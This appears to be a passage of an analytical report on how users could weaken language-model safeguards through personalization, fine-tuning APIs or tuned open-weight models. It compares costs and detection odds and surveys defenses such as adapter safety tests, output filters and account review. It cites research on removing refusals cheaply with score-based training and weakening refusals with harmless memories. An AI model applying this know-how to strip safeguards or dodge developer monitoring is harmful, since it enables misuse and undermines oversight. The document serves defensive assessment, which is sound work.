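A note stops influencing new conversations once it is removed from the context, but the same information may exist in several places. For ChatGPT, OpenAI advises deleting both the saved memory and the chat where the user first shared the information, then checking the memory summary, files and connected apps. It warns that deletions can take time to take effect. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to the information but doesn't delete the original source. A developer investigating an account could suspend its memory until it had found every copy.

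A service can stop using an adapter immediately by no longer loading it. The user then gets answers from the original model and loses all personalization, including the harmless part. Keeping several dated versions of the adapter would let the developer restore the most recent one that passes a safety test. The developer should also exclude the suspicious records from the next round of training, or the problem could return.

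Disabling a fine-tuned model can take more searching. One job may leave several saved copies, and OpenAI's customers can use a fine-tuned model as the base for another job. The developer would then have to examine the original model, every model trained from it directly or indirectly, and all their saved copies. Each job record lists the base model, so the developer can trace the chain as long as the records survive.

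Withdrawing a fine-tuned model may break a legitimate customer's product, so a developer that suspects the customer weakened the safeguards by accident might restrict the model while the customer fixes the data. After a withdrawal, a hostile customer may still have the training file and could submit it again from another account or to another host.

A shared model is the hardest to correct. When a Claude user deletes a chat or turns off the setting that allows training, Anthropic stops using the data for future training, but the data remains in training runs already under way and in finished models. Restoring an earlier model would remove the effect of the bad feedback along with every improvement made since. Retraining would take longer, and the developer would have to find the feedback it wanted to exclude.

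Privacy measures can make that search harder. Anthropic may keep training data in de-identified form for up to five years. If the developer discovers a hostile user after it has unlinked the data from accounts, it may be unable to find that user's contributions by name. It would then have to search for similar content, and deleting the matches could also remove honest feedback on the same subject.

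## Judging which route is easier for a given service

Arguments that personalization is easier mostly concern access, while arguments that it is harder mostly concern how much a user can change once they have access.

### Why personalization might be easier

A personalization user doesn't submit a training file, so the service has no file to reject before personalization begins. This advantage is much smaller when the service trains an adapter for each user than when it relies on stored memory, because the developer still has to assemble each user's ratings and records into a training set and can screen that set like an uploaded file.

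Personalization is also open to almost anyone, since a free account is often enough. The difference in access between personalization and fine-tuning is largest at OpenAI, where newcomers can't fine-tune at all. It is smaller at Google and Microsoft, where a determined person can open a cloud account to fine-tune, so personalization's lower entry requirements mostly add casual users.

The signals that shape a personalized model look ordinary, and a developer has little reason to flag a remark about someone's job. But a user who wants to know whether the remarks have worked must eventually send a harmful request. That request and any harmful answer to it are much easier to detect than the remarks.

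Finally, personalization usually runs on current models, while many fine-tuning services offer older ones. This is the strongest argument, because fine-tuning GPT-4.1 cannot give a customer the abilities of a model released a year and a half later. It is weaker at Google, where customers can fine-tune the fairly recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, and newer models may also refuse more firmly.

### Why personalization might be harder

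A user who only rates answers can't write the answer the model should learn, but work by Microsoft suggests that this may not be much of an obstacle. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that training on a single prompt, with software scoring the model's own answers, weakened refusals in 15 open-weight models. In the one model whose results Microsoft broke down by subject, the effect spread to every category of harmful request tested.

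*TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training from scores with training on written answers. Before training, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 7.75% of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard test. Training on written answers raised the rate to between 22.75% and 44%, depending on the settings. Training from scores raised it to 45%, so someone unable to write the answers would have been at no disadvantage in this comparison.

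In both experiments, the researchers chose the prompts and the scoring rule, and software did the scoring. A personalization user controls much less of the process and has to rate answers by hand. Rating one answer to each of the 4,000 requests in Feng and colleagues' training set would take a person about 67 hours at a minute per answer. So although the experiments show that a developer can't assume a pipeline is safe just because users never write the answers, they don't show that ordinary ratings would remove refusals.

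Personalization may also leave more refusals in place than fine-tuning does. In PS-Bench's main tests, harmless memories more than tripled the rate at which one model gave harmful answers, but the average rate stayed below 31% for every model. These averages don't show the large differences between users. On requests tailored to each simulated user, Guo and colleagues found the largest increase for one who had lost close family and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support.

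A weak effect on safety may also reflect weak personalization. Dong and colleagues found that safety and reasoning scores fell substantially on the two datasets where personalization made predictions of users' preferences much more accurate, but stayed largely stable on the dataset where it barely improved them. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a developer that makes its personalization more effective may also make the model less safe.

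Personalization can be slow. If a service retrains adapters every two weeks and one attempt in ten works, a success takes 20 weeks on average. A fine-tuning customer could make several attempts in an afternoon. The delay discourages users in a hurry, but a patient one can steer several accounts at once. The delay may shrink as methods such as *LoRe* learn a new user's preferences from very little data.

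Filters still check a personalized model's answers, which makes success less likely. This is a reason to doubt that personalization is the easier route, unless the host applies the same filters to fine-tuned models and so reduces the chance of success on both routes.

### Expected cost per success

These arguments pull in different directions, and a simple measure can combine them:

expected cost per success = (c + dL) / s

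Here c is the cost of an attempt, including labor, d is the chance that the developer detects it, L is what the user loses when that happens, and s is the chance of success. On average, each attempt costs c + dL and a success takes 1/s attempts.

The figures in this table are invented:

| Route | c | d | L | s | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning API | $5 | 0.5 | $100 | 0.4 | $137.50 |
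| Per-user adapter | $20 | 0.1 | $20 | 0.1 | $220 |

Fine-tuning is cheaper here, even though the developer detects half of all attempts, because it works four times as often as the adapter. The adapter becomes cheaper once its chance of success passes 0.16, where its expected cost per success is $22 divided by 0.16, or $137.50, the same as fine-tuning's.

The most effective control differs between the two routes. In the fine-tuning example, detection accounts for $50 of the $55 average cost of an attempt, so doubling c raises the cost per success only from $137.50 to $150, while doubling L raises it to $262.50. In the adapter example, the user's own time and money account for $20 of the $22 average, so even a fivefold increase in L, to $100, raises the cost per success only from $220 to $300. Halving the chance of success doubles the cost per success on either route.

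The measure assumes that the user can keep trying and doesn't improve with practice. If identity checks stop a banned user from coming back, the chance of success before the first ban is more informative than an average cost.

Successes can also differ in value. In the example, the fine-tuned model costs $2.75 per answer if it gives 50 useful harmful answers before the developer withdraws it. A set of notes that helps with only one subject might produce a single useful answer. An assessor should therefore define success the same way for every route, for instance as ten useful answers to requests that the original model refuses.

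### Which inputs are known

The money and time an attempt takes are the easiest inputs to estimate. Hosts publish their training fees, and an assessor can time testers as they prepare files, notes or ratings.

How much a customer loses by being caught depends on what opening a new account requires. An assessor can open one, record the time and money it takes, and ask the developer whether it recognizes people it has banned. The developer should also say what it does after blocking a job, because the customer loses very little if the developer takes no action against the account.

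There is little evidence on detection. The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built was a research tool, and its detection rate doesn't show how often any company notices real attempts to misuse fine-tuning. No comparable detection rate exists for attempts to steer a personalization pipeline. A developer could measure one by having testers make such attempts without telling the monitoring team.

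The chance of success, s, is the hardest input to find. The 57% that Kazdan and colleagues reported for GPT-4o is the share of harmful requests that a successfully altered model answered, so it can't be used as s. Researchers mostly publish methods that worked, so their papers rarely show how many attempts failed. For deliberately steered per-user adapters, no one has published either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests that an altered model answers.

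The threshold is still useful because a developer can test against it. If testers made 18 independent attempts to steer an adapter and all failed, the developer could be about 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt was below 0.16. That conclusion would apply only to people about as skilled as the testers.

### Three services

The next table applies the measure to three kinds of service, again with invented figures. The last column lists the control that would make the most difference for each service.

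| Service | c | d | L | s | Cost per success | Cost with the added control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with stored memory only | $5 | 0.05 | $20 | 0.05 | $120 | $1,200, with a filter that stops 90% of harmful answers |
| Per-user adapters trained from ratings, untested | $20 | 0.1 | $20 | 0.1 | $220 | $1,100, with a test that stops 80% of weakened adapters |
| Fine-tuning API with data screening and post-training evaluation | $5 | 0.5 | $0 | 0.4 | $12.50 | $137.50, if detection costs the customer $100 |

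For a service that offers only stored memory, the deciding factor is how much the notes add to what the user could achieve by typing the same text into an ordinary message. If they add little, users gain little by misusing the memory feature, even though it is easy to do.

A filter on the answers is the most effective control because it works whatever the notes contain. The reminder that Guo and colleagues tested cut harmful answers by an average of 27.4%. A cut of that size would raise the invented cost from $120 to about $165, while the filter would raise it to $1,200. The filter would also alert the developer to repeated attempts, which would raise the cost further.

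The PS-Bench results are a poor guide if the assistant can also use tools, such as search or location services. Guo and colleagues tested only text conversations and left the combination of memory and tools for later work. A filter that reads only the final answer could miss harm done through a tool, so the developer would need to check the assistant's tool use too.

When a service trains an adapter for each user from their ratings, which route is easier depends on whether one person's ratings can make a rare harmful answer common. The experiments by Microsoft and by Feng and colleagues make this plausible, but neither used a real person's ratings. Until a developer measures this, calling the service harder to misuse than a fine-tuning API is a guess. The service also doesn't test its adapters, so it would load one that had accidentally removed the model's refusals.

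Testing each new adapter for safety before it goes into use would have the largest effect on which route is easier. Wang and colleagues recommend a fallback without personalization, which the service could use when an adapter fails the test, and cautious defaults when the evidence about a user is weak.

Testing a million adapters is expensive, so a developer might first try to repair them all automatically. *CSULoRA* (2026) estimates which parts of the weights are related to safety by comparing a model before and after its safety training, then shrinks the parts of an adapter that overlap with those parts. The method needs no retraining, and in the paper's experiments it substantially reduced harmful answers while keeping most of the adapter's usefulness. However, the estimate may miss some of what makes a model refuse.

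*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a fixed safety module when the adapter is trained. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) restores refusals to adapters that have lost them, but assumes that whoever trained the adapter did not plan for the repair. A hostile user might plan for it, so a repaired adapter still needs at least a sample of safety tests.

For a service that offers fine-tuning with screening and evaluation, which route is easier depends mainly on what happens to a customer who fails these checks. This customer has more control over the model than anyone using the other two services, and can correct a rejected file and resubmit it. If a failed job has no consequences, detection adds nothing to the cost, and the expected cost per success is only $12.50 even though the host blocks many attempts.

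A better safety test that halved the chance of success would raise this to $25, while making each detected attempt cost the customer $100 would raise it to $137.50. An account review after repeated failures, backed by an identity check that makes a banned account hard to replace, would therefore change the verdict most. A person should make the final decision, because honest customers also fail these tests.

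### Tuning an open-weight model instead

Instead of using a hosted service, someone who wants a model without refusals can download an open-weight model and train it on rented or owned hardware, where the developer can't screen the data, test the result or close an account. In the cost measure, d falls to about zero and the expected cost is c/s.

The computing is cheap for small models. Feng and colleagues used between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours (hours on one specialized processor, here an Nvidia H200) to weaken refusals in three models with roughly three to eight billion parameters. At an assumed rental price of $4 per hour, that costs $4 to $7.32.

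Harmful-answer rates on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests, were 5.8% to 20.1% before the most effective training and 72.5% to 83.7% after it. For comparison, Feng and colleagues cite 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours for teaching a model to follow instructions from scratch.

Trying to remove a model's safeguards can also damage the model. Under one setting, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on written harmful answers cut its accuracy on school math problems from 89.4% to 33.2%. Training from scores left it at 89.2%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model without refusals will be too damaged to be useful.

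Some open models refuse less to begin with. A seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 37.4% of the StrongREJECT requests before anyone had altered it.

Labor and skill add to the cost. In another invented example, someone spends $8 on computing and four hours of labor at $30 per hour, with an 80% chance of success. The expected cost per success is $160, slightly more than fine-tuning through the API in the earlier example, but this person can keep using the result because nobody can withdraw it.

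The largest open models are harder to work with because they need so much memory. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, which take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. Holding them would take five processors with 100 gigabytes of available memory each, and training needs more. The costs that Feng and colleagues measured therefore don't apply to the best open models. People with ordinary computers have to wait for smaller models to catch up, which takes a year or less according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (August 2025).

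Developers can make future open models more resistant to attack. The defense proposed by Feng and colleagues limits how much a model's answers to harmful requests can vary, so training from scores has little to reward. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it reduced the harmful-answer rate after an attack from 78.9% to 0.3% on StrongREJECT. But the developer has to apply it before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that sharing weights is irreversible and that a developer can't make users adopt a corrected version.

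### When an open model is good enough

The best open models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on December 3 by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the leading open model from the United States, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

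The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June.

Many models that customers can fine-tune are further behind than that. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability score. In its May 2026 comparison, GPT-4o scored 129.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 137.6, while Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download, scored 151.6. Even GPT-5, which Microsoft lets a few customers train, scored 150.0. Someone with the skill and hardware to run Kimi K2.6 would have to go to a lot of trouble to remove GPT-4.1's refusals, and would end up with a weaker model.

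This reasoning doesn't cover every fine-tuning service. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 156.3 in the same comparison, and Google's customers can now train a later Flash model. Open models have also improved since May, so an assessor would need current scores for both the later Flash model and open models.

Both hosted routes are unattractive when an open model can already do the harmful task. Many requests that models refuse, such as how to cheat on taxes, require little ability. Open models can also do some serious tasks. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Someone who wanted that kind of help would have little reason to risk an account with a closed developer.

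The hosted routes remain attractive for tasks that only the strongest models can do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A six-month lead can matter a great deal if the stronger models can break into systems that nobody has had time to protect. Personalization is the greater concern here wherever it is available on the newest model and fine-tuning is not.

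Chat assistants also remain attractive to people without technical skill, because anyone can type a note into one, while training an open model takes some knowledge and suitable hardware. Hosting sites can remove altered models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Removal would do little to stop someone who can do the training themselves.

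A developer is still responsible when personalization weakens a model's safeguards by accident, even if open models would give the same answers. For example, a grieving user whose saved memories make an assistant more willing to discuss self-harm isn't trying to remove its safeguards and won't go looking for another model.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones. Stricter rules for hosted services would prevent accidental harm and protect the most capable models, but they would do much less about tasks that a downloaded model can already perform.

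An assessor can measure what the hosted service adds by giving the same harmful test requests to the best available open model, after removing its refusals in a secure setting. If the open model gives useful answers to 80 of 100 requests, the other 20 are where a skilled attacker would most clearly gain from the hosted service. Open models trail hosted ones by about three months overall, so the assessor should repeat the comparison at least every three months.
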